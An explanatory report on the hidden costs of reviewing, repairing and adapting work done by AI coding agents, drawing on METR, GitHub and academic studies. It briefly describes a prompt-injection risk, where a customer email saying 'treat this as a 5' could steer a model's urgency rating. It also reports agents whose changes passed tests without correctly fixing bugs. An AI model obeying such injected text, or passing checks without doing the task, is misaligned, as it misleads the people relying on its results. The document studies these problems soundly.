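# Why AI agents' mistakes are costly to maintain: review, repair and model upgrades

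## Background: the workflows agents build and the work left to people

Maintaining an AI agent's work takes people's time after the agent has finished. They check the work, fix its mistakes, and adapt it when the underlying AI model changes or disappears. Software needed upkeep before AI, but since 2025 agents have come to write a large share of new code, and people still do much of the upkeep. Researchers and companies have now published a fair amount of data on how much this upkeep costs and who pays for it, though some of the data comes from firms with a product to sell.

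### Models, agents and pull requests

Here, "model" means a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text in response to text. The prompt is the text someone sends the model, containing instructions and any material they concern. Firms mostly use models that run on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They reach these models over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and gets answers back.

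An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database. A coding agent asked to fix a fault can open the files, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. The model alone produces only text, so an agent also needs a harness, which is the program, instructions and tools around the model that carry out the actions specified in that text and pass the results back. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the word "scaffold" for much the same thing in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) distinguishes agents, which can finish long and complex tasks with some autonomy, from earlier coding assistants, which suggest code while a person works.

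Programmers save their work in small steps called commits and submit a batch of commits to colleagues as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that someone can accept (merge), send back or reject. Before the merge, the change normally has to pass tests, which are small programs that run the code on a known input and report a failure if the output is wrong. Then a person reads the change, usually the one responsible for that part of the code. Andrea Griffiths warns in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, that this routine breaks down once one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning.

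### How much agents write, and how long their tasks are

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The figures come from GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which puts the September count at 110 million, roughly six times the number in March. GitHub says growth picked up around June and mentions better models, better tools and more agents running in the cloud, without crediting any one of them. These figures measure activity and don't show whether the code was any good.

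Other ways of counting give lower numbers. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by the small research firm Amplifying, counts the visible marks that agents leave, such as a signature on a commit. It found such marks on 21% of the 1,805 recent public pull requests in its sample, and on 30.1% in a wider search of October's pull requests across 32 programming languages. Both figures are minimums, because some agents leave no signature, some ways of merging remove it, and work in private company projects can't be seen from outside. An earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), used similar traces to estimate that between 15.85% and 22.60% of the 129,134 projects it examined had adopted agents at all, when the tools were only months old.

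Some individual companies report higher shares. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes, however, that nobody has measured the industry-wide share.

The tasks have grown longer too. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The hours indicate the task's difficulty, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than the expert. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI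 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the result, which is that the newest models finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have a clear success criterion that a program can check. They resemble work that a new hire or freelancer could do with little knowledge of the project. Work inside a company is rarely so neat, and agents succeed at it less often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own researchers and the agents they use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from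 13% to 35%, so about two in three of these longer tasks still failed or needed a person. The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some successful tasks also involved human help. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

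Epoch AI, a research group, studied how agents affect individual output among 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each merged pull request without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. Their colleagues still have to read all the code, however long it would have taken to write by hand.

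### Code an agent wrote, and workflows that run on a model

People use "AI-built software" for two arrangements that behave quite differently when a model changes.

Suppose an agent writes a program that adds sales tax to invoices. Once someone has merged it, the program is ordinary code that runs without calling a model. If the provider then withdraws the agent's model, the program will still produce invoices exactly as before, including any mistakes. The firm may notice a difference the next time it asks an agent to change the program.

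Now suppose the program sends each customer's query to a model and files the query under the heading the model returns. Replacing the model can then change where the same query is filed, even if nobody changes the code. A workflow is a repeatable chain of steps that turns inputs into a result, and in this kind of workflow a model does some of the steps anew on every run.

Code may or may not call a model when it runs, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Many workflows are written by an agent and also depend on a model, which may not be the one the agent used. For example, one company's agent may have written code that sends requests to another company's cheaper model. The pull request counts above measure only who wrote the code, not how much of the new code will need attention when a provider changes its models.

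### An example: rating customer emails by urgency

Take a small firm that sells and services coffee machines. Its support inbox is overflowing, so the manager asks an agent to build a workflow that sorts the mail. The agent produces code that does the following every few minutes:

1. It fetches new emails from the inbox.
2. It puts the text of each email into a prompt and sends it to a model through an API, asking for an urgency rating from 1 to 5.
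3. It writes the rating to a database, from which the support staff take the most urgent cases.

Ordinary code fetches the mail and writes to the database, and a model does the rating. The agent may need less than an hour to build all of this, and its tests pass.

Someone still has to decide whether to switch the workflow on. GitHub's Griffiths worries most about code that compiles, passes every test and is still wrong, and one of her examples is an off-by-one error in reading results page by page. In the firm's case, the mail server might send messages fifty at a time while the agent's code drops the last message of each batch. A test with three sample emails would not catch this. The person checking also has to read some real emails alongside their ratings to judge whether the ratings are right, because the code alone can't show that. Griffiths also warns against workflows that paste text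 from strangers into a prompt without precautions, because the text may contain its own instructions. For example, a customer could write "treat this as a 5" in an email.

Suppose the reviewer misses the dropped emails. This is a silent error, meaning that nothing crashes and no failure message appears. Two months later, a café owner rings to ask why nobody has answered about a leaking boiler. Someone has to trace the complaint back through the database to the code that fetches the mail, correct that code, find the other lost messages and apologise to their senders. If the firm has since had an agent build a monthly report from the database, those reports are wrong too. Whoever makes the repair will probably start by working out how the code works, because no one at the firm wrote it.

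Perhaps a year later, the provider retires the model, and every request for a rating fails after the announced date. The firm picks a new model, which might answer "4, reported leak" where the old one answered "4", breaking the code that expects a bare number. Everyone would notice that failure. It would be harder to notice if the new model answered in the right form but gave twice as many 5s, so that the staff's queue of urgent cases no longer separated a leak from a late delivery. To check for this, someone has to run old emails through both models and compare the ratings, then rewrite the prompt until the new ratings are usable.

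### Review, repair and adaptation

The coffee-machine firm has had to do three kinds of work: review, repair and adaptation. Review is the time and attention people spend deciding whether they can use an agent's output. Repair is finding and fixing faults in output that someone has already accepted, and fixing whatever those faults have damaged since. Adaptation is getting a system to perform as well on a new model as it did on the old one. Only workflows that run on a model need adaptation in this direct form, but all agent-written code needs review and repair.

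Working programmers readily report the first two kinds of work, review and repair. In *Beyond code generation*, a GitHub guide for developers, Liffen and Holleran (2026) write, "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't." In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and engineers need that understanding to repair code as much as to review it. Another survey, covered in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), identified debugging, understanding and maintaining code as the main bottleneck. Both surveys deserve some caution, because a vendor of AI code review sponsored LeadDev's (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents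 are reviewing their own code*) and Undo, which sells tools for tracing faults to their cause, commissioned the other.

Fewer surveys cover adaptation, but METR's own work is an example. Before it can start the real test runs on a new model, METR has to set up access, choose a harness, and make adjustments until failures unrelated to the model's ability go away. The whole process, including the runs and the checks on their results, typically takes at least one to two weeks. When METR moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) says this was partly because some models were no longer publicly available and others, very old ones such as GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the harness. A testing organisation meets this problem far more often than a coffee-machine firm does, but it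 also has specialists to deal with it.

These costs are hard to see when someone decides to use an agent. The saving is immediate and goes to the person who set the agent to work, as it did to the manager who had a working sorter the same afternoon. A colleague spends the hours on review. The repair comes two months later and looks like a customer-service problem, and the adaptation comes out of next year's budget. A firm can also avoid the cost of review by skipping it. Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests that sizeable public projects had merged in August or just before, and found that 56% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and some of those changes were no doubt trivial, but for the rest, skipping review saves time overall only if the extra repair takes less time than the review would have. Whether the agent was worth using depends on how the time spent checking its work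 compares with the time the job would have taken by hand.

Chen and Stratton provide the best evidence that agents create work for other people. They used records of some 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them later or never. After adoption, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that firms finished and put into use did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Figures for individual programmers would have shown only the increase in output. Since the data ended, agents' share of pull requests on GitHub has more than doubled and the models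 have improved, so the delays at review may have grown or shrunk.

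## When checking an agent's work costs more than doing it yourself

Agents can still be worth using despite the slower reviews that Chen and Stratton found. A long review can be worthwhile if the job would have taken much longer by hand, or if a missed mistake would have been very expensive. To weigh these factors, a firm has to separate three costs that people tend to treat as one.

Checking has a cost on every task, including those the agent got right, while fixing has a cost only when the check finds a mistake. If the check misses a mistake and the output goes into use, the cost of that escaped error includes tracing the fault later, the repair described in the previous section, and any damage done in the meantime. That cost often falls on someone other than the checker.

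### Loud errors and silent errors

An error is loud when it stops the work or produces a failure message, and silent when it does neither. The coffee-machine firm had a loud error when its provider retired the model, while its dropped emails were a silent one. Loud errors take little checking, because people learn at once that something is wrong and usually roughly where.

An agent can pass on a silent error even when its reasoning is sound. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent variants of one query to a commercial database that lets users filter by job seniority and company size. The query for vice-presidents returned 28,417 results when the company size was written "51,200", the vendor's own format. With a hyphen in place of the comma, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Writing "vice_president" where the vendor expects "vp" returned zero. Every query returned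 the standard success code. An agent using the hyphen would report a figure almost six times too high, and nothing about it would look odd to the reader.

Silent errors can also last a long time. Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 of them over about eight weeks in one personal-assistant system that ran some 40 scheduled jobs. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and the system's 4,286 tests kept passing through most of them. In one case, a bug saved an error message where a model's source material should have been. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it out as a routine digest. The crucial fix was a few characters long. Across the incidents, noticing the problem took ten to a hundred times longer than repairing it, and in about 70% of cases a person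 found the problem by reading the output. Wu counted only failures that had already got past the automated checks, so the study can't be used to estimate how often tests miss errors.

Whether an error goes unnoticed also depends on the user. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure invisible when the user doesn't catch it or react to it. By that definition, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least experienced users of AI and 22.1% among the most fluent. But the fluent users also ran into failures more often, in 64% of their interactions compared with 24% for the beginners. Multiplying these rates gives an invisible failure in roughly one in seven of the fluent users' interactions and one in five of the beginners', a much smaller gap than the one between 22.1% and 85.6%.

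### The expected time of a delegated task

Suppose someone can either do a task by hand or give it to an agent. The expected cost of delegating it, in minutes of people's time, is

**T = b + v + p[cf + (1 − c)L]**

where

- b is the time to brief the agent;
- v is the time to review the output;
- p is the chance that the output contains a serious error;
- c is the share of serious errors that the review catches;
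- f is the time to fix an error the review has caught, including checking the fix;
- L is the loss from an escaped error, converted into minutes.

People spend b and v minutes every time. If there is a serious error, the review catches it with probability c, and someone spends f minutes fixing it. If the review misses it, someone eventually loses L minutes.

Skipping the review sets both v and c to zero, which leaves b + pL. The difference between the two totals is pc(L − f) − v, so review pays when

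**pc(L − f) > v**

The left side is the chance that the review catches a serious error, multiplied by the minutes saved by catching it early.

For example, suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, with b = 5, v = 15, c = 0.8 and f = 30. These numbers are illustrative, as are the error rates and losses in the table.

| Chance of a serious error (p) | Loss if it escapes (L) | Delegated with review | Delegated without review |
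|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 minutes | 36.8 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 20% | 1,500 minutes | 84.8 minutes | 305 minutes |
| 5% | 1,500 minutes | 36.2 minutes | 80 minutes |

The first total is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 300) = 36.8 minutes. Using the agent there saves 23 minutes if someone reviews its work and adds five if nobody does. If an error that gets past review takes up 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, review is still far better than no review, but doing the task by hand is better than both. The total with review is then 84.8 minutes, of which 20 go on briefing and checking and 60 come from errors that the check misses.

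Cutting the error rate to 5% makes delegation worthwhile again, but only with review. At this level of loss, the 15-minute review is worth doing unless p falls below 15 ÷ (0.8 × 1,470), or about 1.3%, so even an agent that gets 98% of such tasks right still needs checking.

If someone spends five minutes briefing the agent and fifteen reviewing its work, even a perfect agent can't bring the total below 20 minutes, so the speedup can never exceed threefold. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks that take experts seven hours on average. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also considered a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert reviews the output and does the task personally if the output isn't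 good enough. Lijo reports that this arrangement made the work between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster with GPT-5, a 2025 model. Even if every output had been right, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. Newer models may come closer to that limit, but raising it requires faster review. The calculation also leaves out L, because it assigns no cost to errors that the expert misses.

A person who delegates can rationally leave out L if someone else bears the loss. Suppose that in the last row of the table only 150 of the 1,500 minutes fall on that person. They now lose 22.7 minutes on average if they review and 12.5 if they don't, so they skip the review, and the firm as a whole loses 80 minutes per task instead of 36.2. *AI Debt* compares unchecked output to a loan that someone other than the borrower often has to repay. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and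 Vishnoi, 2026) formally models the same conflict between worker and employer. In the model, as checking gets harder for workers, they switch abruptly from careful checking to none once they cross a threshold. The switch from working by hand to delegating is just as abrupt, so two people of nearly equal skill can behave very differently. A better AI model can leave the employer worse off by leading some workers to delegate without checking.

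### Why checking has no natural end

The example assumed a fifteen-minute review, but a real reviewer has to decide when to stop. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why that is hard in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation. Someone writing a report can usually tell when it is finished, or at least good enough, but a reviewer doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. After finding an error, the reviewer has to check the correction and look for others. A reviewer who finds nothing still doesn't know whether to stop, and may feel that the time was wasted.

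Feigh calls this time and mental effort the verification burden, citing a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems for the term. She traces the problem to 1985, when the cognitive engineer David Woods described a double bind in which the machine makes the practical decisions while a person stays responsible for the result. The reviewer also starts with less knowledge than an author would have. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered material they had produced far better than material they had only read. She does not claim that AI carries a universal "tax" of this kind, since other studies have found real gains in office work.

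Under the formula, each review that finds nothing lowers the chance of a serious error, but never to zero. The chance was 20% before the review and is just under 5% after fifteen minutes in which the reviewer finds nothing. A second fifteen minutes with the same result, equally good at catching whatever is left, would bring it down to 1%.

In theory there is still a best time to stop, which Lijo derives by treating review as a search. If k is the average time it takes to find an existing error, the chance of having found it after v minutes is 1 − e^(−v/k). Each minute adds less than the one before, and the reviewer should stop when another minute would save less than a minute of expected loss. That happens at v = k ln[p(L − f)/k]. Catching 80% of errors in fifteen minutes corresponds to a k of about 9.3 minutes. For the first row of the table, the best review then lasts 16 minutes, so fifteen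 was about right. For the second row it lasts 32 minutes, so under these assumptions the reviewer stopped too soon. Reviewing for the full 32 minutes would cut the expected total time for delegating from 84.8 minutes to about 52, which is less than doing the task by hand would take.

To use this rule, a reviewer must know p, L and k beforehand, and p is particularly easy to misjudge. In an example of Lijo's where k is 5 minutes, someone who underestimates the agent's error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes after accounting for the extra escaped errors. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes. The rule also assumes that a reviewer who looks long enough will find any error. That won't happen if the reviewer can't recognise the mistake when they see it, a problem Feigh warns of when people use AI to produce work they can't evaluate. The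 additional 17 minutes would not help them.

As p falls, a reviewer following the rule cuts checking time by just enough to keep the share of tasks with an escaped error the same. In the 1,500-minute example, that share is about 0.6% whether the agent errs on 20% of tasks or on 5%. So a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is so good that nobody should check it at all. This is a prediction that Lijo's experiment didn't test. The experiment covered other parts of the model and used AI reviewers instead of people.

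### Work that is easy or hard to check

How long a task takes to do is a poor predictor of how long it takes to check. Mathematical proofs written for a proof assistant such as Lean are an extreme case. A computer checks every step and reports any that are invalid, so an agent can fail thousands of times before it succeeds without anyone having to review the failures. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because the computer would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But that may mean reading only a few pages, while finding the proof could have taken a specialist years.

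A summary of a research literature is one of the hardest kinds of work to check. To confirm that each sentence matches the paper it describes, the reviewer has to read the papers, which is most of the work of writing the summary. Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing in the summary shows that an important study is missing, and the only sure way to find out is to repeat the search. If a 60-minute task takes five minutes to explain to the agent and 55 minutes to check properly, the person saves no time even when the summary is perfect.

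So people check the parts that are quick to check. They can confirm in seconds that a cited paper exists, but they have to read it to tell whether it supports the claim. Lawyers have been arguing over whether the need for checking leaves AI legal research with any value. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) disputes the idea that checking cancels out the benefit, arguing that verification is part of a lawyer's job and that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on anyway. One commenter replied that checking is different when the AI may have made the cases up. The reply has some force, because a lawyer working from a law library wouldn't have had to look for invented cases.

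MIT Sloan observes that people have so far adopted AI mostly where they can check the output quickly, and gives summaries as one example. A summary is quick to check when it covers one document the reader already knows, but much less so when it covers fifty they don't. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* argues that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, but that the gains can disappear where mistakes do serious harm and correctness is hard to observe. A task that is hard to check can still suit an agent if mistakes would do little harm, as with a list of ideas for a party.

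### People make mistakes too

The comparison so far favors doing the task by hand, because it assumes that the 60 minutes of human work produce no errors. If that work contains a serious undetected error with probability h, the expected total for doing the task by hand is 60 + hL minutes. In the second row of the table, delegation with a fifteen-minute review came to 84.8 minutes, which equals the total for manual work when h is about 1.7%. Someone who makes a serious undetected error more often than once in 60 tasks would therefore do better to delegate. The reviewed agent work would still contain more errors, at 4% of tasks, but the time saved would outweigh the extra errors.

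To turn this into a figure a manager could use, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the additional errors that escape per task. If h is 1%, delegating in the example saves 35.2 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, so it is worthwhile as long as an escaped error does less than about 1,170 minutes' worth of damage. Working this out requires the same audit of human and agent work, ideally by someone who can't tell which is which, and few firms know their own h. The available comparisons at least give reason not to assume that it is zero. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare unlabelled work by AI models and by experts with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals rated the output of Claude Opus 4.1, another 2025 model, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. They judged overall quality and didn't count errors,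 so their ratings can't supply a value for h.

Human error also matters when a task is delegated, because a person who rejects the agent's version and redoes the task can get it wrong. Huang and colleagues include this possibility in their model. Some review would have happened even without the agent, since programmers normally read each other's pull requests, so only the extra time spent reviewing agent-written code should count against the agent.

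### Making the check cheaper

A firm can also try to reduce v. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, draws on 1,110 comments that Google engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025 about AI tools in their work. In all ten kinds of use, from writing code to learning, engineers reported working faster but also complained about the overhead of verification. Baolin and Harvey recommend splitting AI-generated changes into small batches that people can review and test. They also suggest that spending on automated tests may bring more than spending on better manual review.

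Tests expose silent errors only if someone has anticipated them. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's automated audit, as it stood before each one, could not have caught any of them, though it would have given a partial early warning in two. The guards Wu added afterwards blocked a recurrence, at least in part, in 13 of the 15. Some tests had passed because they relied on the same wrong assumption as the code, which is a particular danger when an agent writes both. Automated tests can therefore greatly reduce p for familiar faults, and the reviewer's remaining time is best spent on unfamiliar ones.

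Another easy measure is to let the agent decline to answer. In the experiments in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents tended to give a number even after a warning that the data behind it was suspect. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Someone then has to find the missing number another way, but they know it is missing. The instruction worked better for some models than others, and only blocking suspect results in the harness was reliable across all of them.

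Checking a random one in ten tasks cuts the average review time from 15 minutes per task to 1.5, but it also cuts the share of errors caught from 80% to 8%. Both sides of the inequality shrink by a factor of ten, so for one-off errors, sampling is worthwhile in the same circumstances as checking everything. Sampling is more useful when errors repeat. If the coffee-machine firm had found one dropped email in a sample, it could have traced the cause and recovered the rest.

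A sample also lets the firm estimate p and decide whether checking is still necessary. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to this decision, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold if it divides three by that threshold and audits about that many tasks without finding an error. For the 1.3% threshold above, that means around 235 tasks in a row. At fifteen minutes each, the audits would take almost 59 hours, and they would have to be more thorough than a review that misses one error in five. The result would hold only for that kind of task and that agent, so the firm would have to start the count again if it switched to a new model.

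## How much reviewing agents' work needs

The worked example in the previous section used an invented review time (fifteen minutes) and error rate (20%). Real values are hard to find because hardly anyone records how long a reviewer spends on a change. Researchers have instead measured things such as whether reviewers accept agents' work, how long programmers take with and without AI, how long changes stay open, and how many hours people think they spend checking.

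### Hands-on time, waiting time and rounds

In reports on code review, "review time" can mean hands-on time, which someone spends reading a change, running it and writing comments, or waiting time, when the change sits in a queue. Some reports instead count rounds, the number of times a change goes back to its author and returns for review.

Suppose a programmer submits an agent's change on Monday morning. A colleague opens it on Tuesday afternoon, reads for twenty minutes and asks for a correction. The agent makes the correction within the hour, but the colleague doesn't get back to it until Thursday, and approves it after ten more minutes of review. The change took two rounds of review and was open for three days. The delay matters if a customer needs the fix, but the firm has paid for only thirty minutes of the colleague's time.

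Waiting time can also rise much faster than the amount of work. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, changes arrive at random for a single reviewer. The average wait is the average length of a review multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews. At 60% the wait is 1.5 times the length of a review, and at 80% it is four times. A third more changes, each taking as long to review as before, would move the reviewer from 60% to 80% and raise the wait by 167%.

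Some public projects can no longer keep up with their queue of pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel, had almost 800 pull requests waiting by late June. Other projects, including Flue and tldraw, now refuse pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI usually wrote them.

Agents can also add rounds of review with almost no effort from the person submitting the change. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, reports often receiving what look like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting on a change. Each reply gives Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion and two other data-processing projects, more to read. Some contributors submitted more than ten pull requests in a day, so DataFusion limited how many a person can have open. Lamb now plans to concentrate on changes from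 people who use the software.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

A March 2026 METR study gives the best evidence on how often reviewers find something wrong. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent tries to fix each problem, and automated tests check the result. Most of the fixes are small. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's annotators estimated an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%.

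METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any particular change came from. They either accepted each one or requested revisions, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but to ignore missing tests, because the agents' instructions hadn't asked for proper ones.

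The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had merged every one. Reviewers disagree about style and about how finished a change has to be, so some of the agents' changes would have been rejected even if a human had written them. METR corrects for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Most of the rejected human changes probably needed little more work, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

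After this correction, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged their fix for about 23%, or 34% after the correction. On these figures, maintainers would reject about four in ten of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for their strictness with human code. METR's own summary gives the share as roughly half.

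The correction is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human changes. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. Across that range, the corrected gap would still be about 15 to 29 points. METR also checked whether the automated tests were too strict by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found a valid fix for only one of the problems.

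The maintainers mainly rejected changes that didn't properly solve the problem, broke other code, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more often that it had passed them without a correct fix. They accepted Claude Opus 4's changes little more often overall, but on many problems where 3.7 had failed the tests, they now objected only to code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

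These faults take different amounts of work to find and fix. A maintainer can spot a formatting problem at a glance and tell the agent to correct it. But the maintainer has to understand both the bug and the code to notice that a change that passes every test doesn't fix the bug. A rejection rate counts the two cases equally, so it is a poor guide to hands-on time.

METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write a proper version from scratch. The ratio of the first to the second would have shown directly how much of the time saved is spent on review, but METR's report gives neither figure.

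The agents had only one attempt at each problem, while a human author would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code, and expects better instructions to remove many of the complaints. The setting was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the human changes. The corrected gap ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest, where it depended on one person's judgment.

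It is harder to tell whether newer agents have closed the gap. Maintainers' acceptance rates improved about 10 points a year more slowly than test results, but the difference was barely significant and largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

Some more recent evidence comes from outside METR. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, November 2026) gave a more favourable account. De Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library. Over the past year, AI-written fixes have gone from plainly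 wrong or superficial to roughly right. That should mean fewer corrections, but someone still has to read the changes. De Icaza's account also doesn't contradict Lamb's, which objects mostly to the number and size of the changes and to how little contributors explain about the problem they are solving.

### How long the corrections take

An earlier study by METR (2025) estimated how long it takes to make an agent's change usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had originally taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish each one, a little over half the time the original work had taken.

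The estimate for changes that had passed the tests was 26 minutes, but there were only four of these. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff could compare each change with the finished human version, whereas a reviewer at work would first have to find what was missing. The two projects also have unusually high standards, so the same changes might have needed less work elsewhere.

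In the delegation formula, the 42 minutes are a rough real-world value for the time to fix an error. Even if every change needed that much repair, the agent would save a maintainer time as long as briefing it and reviewing its work took less than 36 minutes in total and no serious error got through. So an agent can be worth using even if none of its work is ready to merge, although the margin was thin with a 2025 model.

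### Whether programmers finish sooner

Another approach is to time the whole task. A programmer who uses an agent has to give it instructions, wait, read the result and correct it. A trial that compares how long tasks take with and without AI counts all of that time, but not the time colleagues spend reviewing the finished change.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed a lot since then.

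In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
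| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having saved no time. METR nevertheless believes the true gain was larger than these estimates, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more developers unwilling to join.

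Timing a task had also become harder for developers who ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. Some said the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, so work finished in less time wasn't always of the same quality.

A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the idea that the missing tasks mattered. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Adding more such tasks would raise the average, but 12% is still far from the twofold or twentyfold gains that some people describe. The tasks developers never submitted could have shown much bigger gains. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) wrote that recent models "cause material acceleration", which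 is a stronger claim than the trial's intervals would support without METR's interviews.

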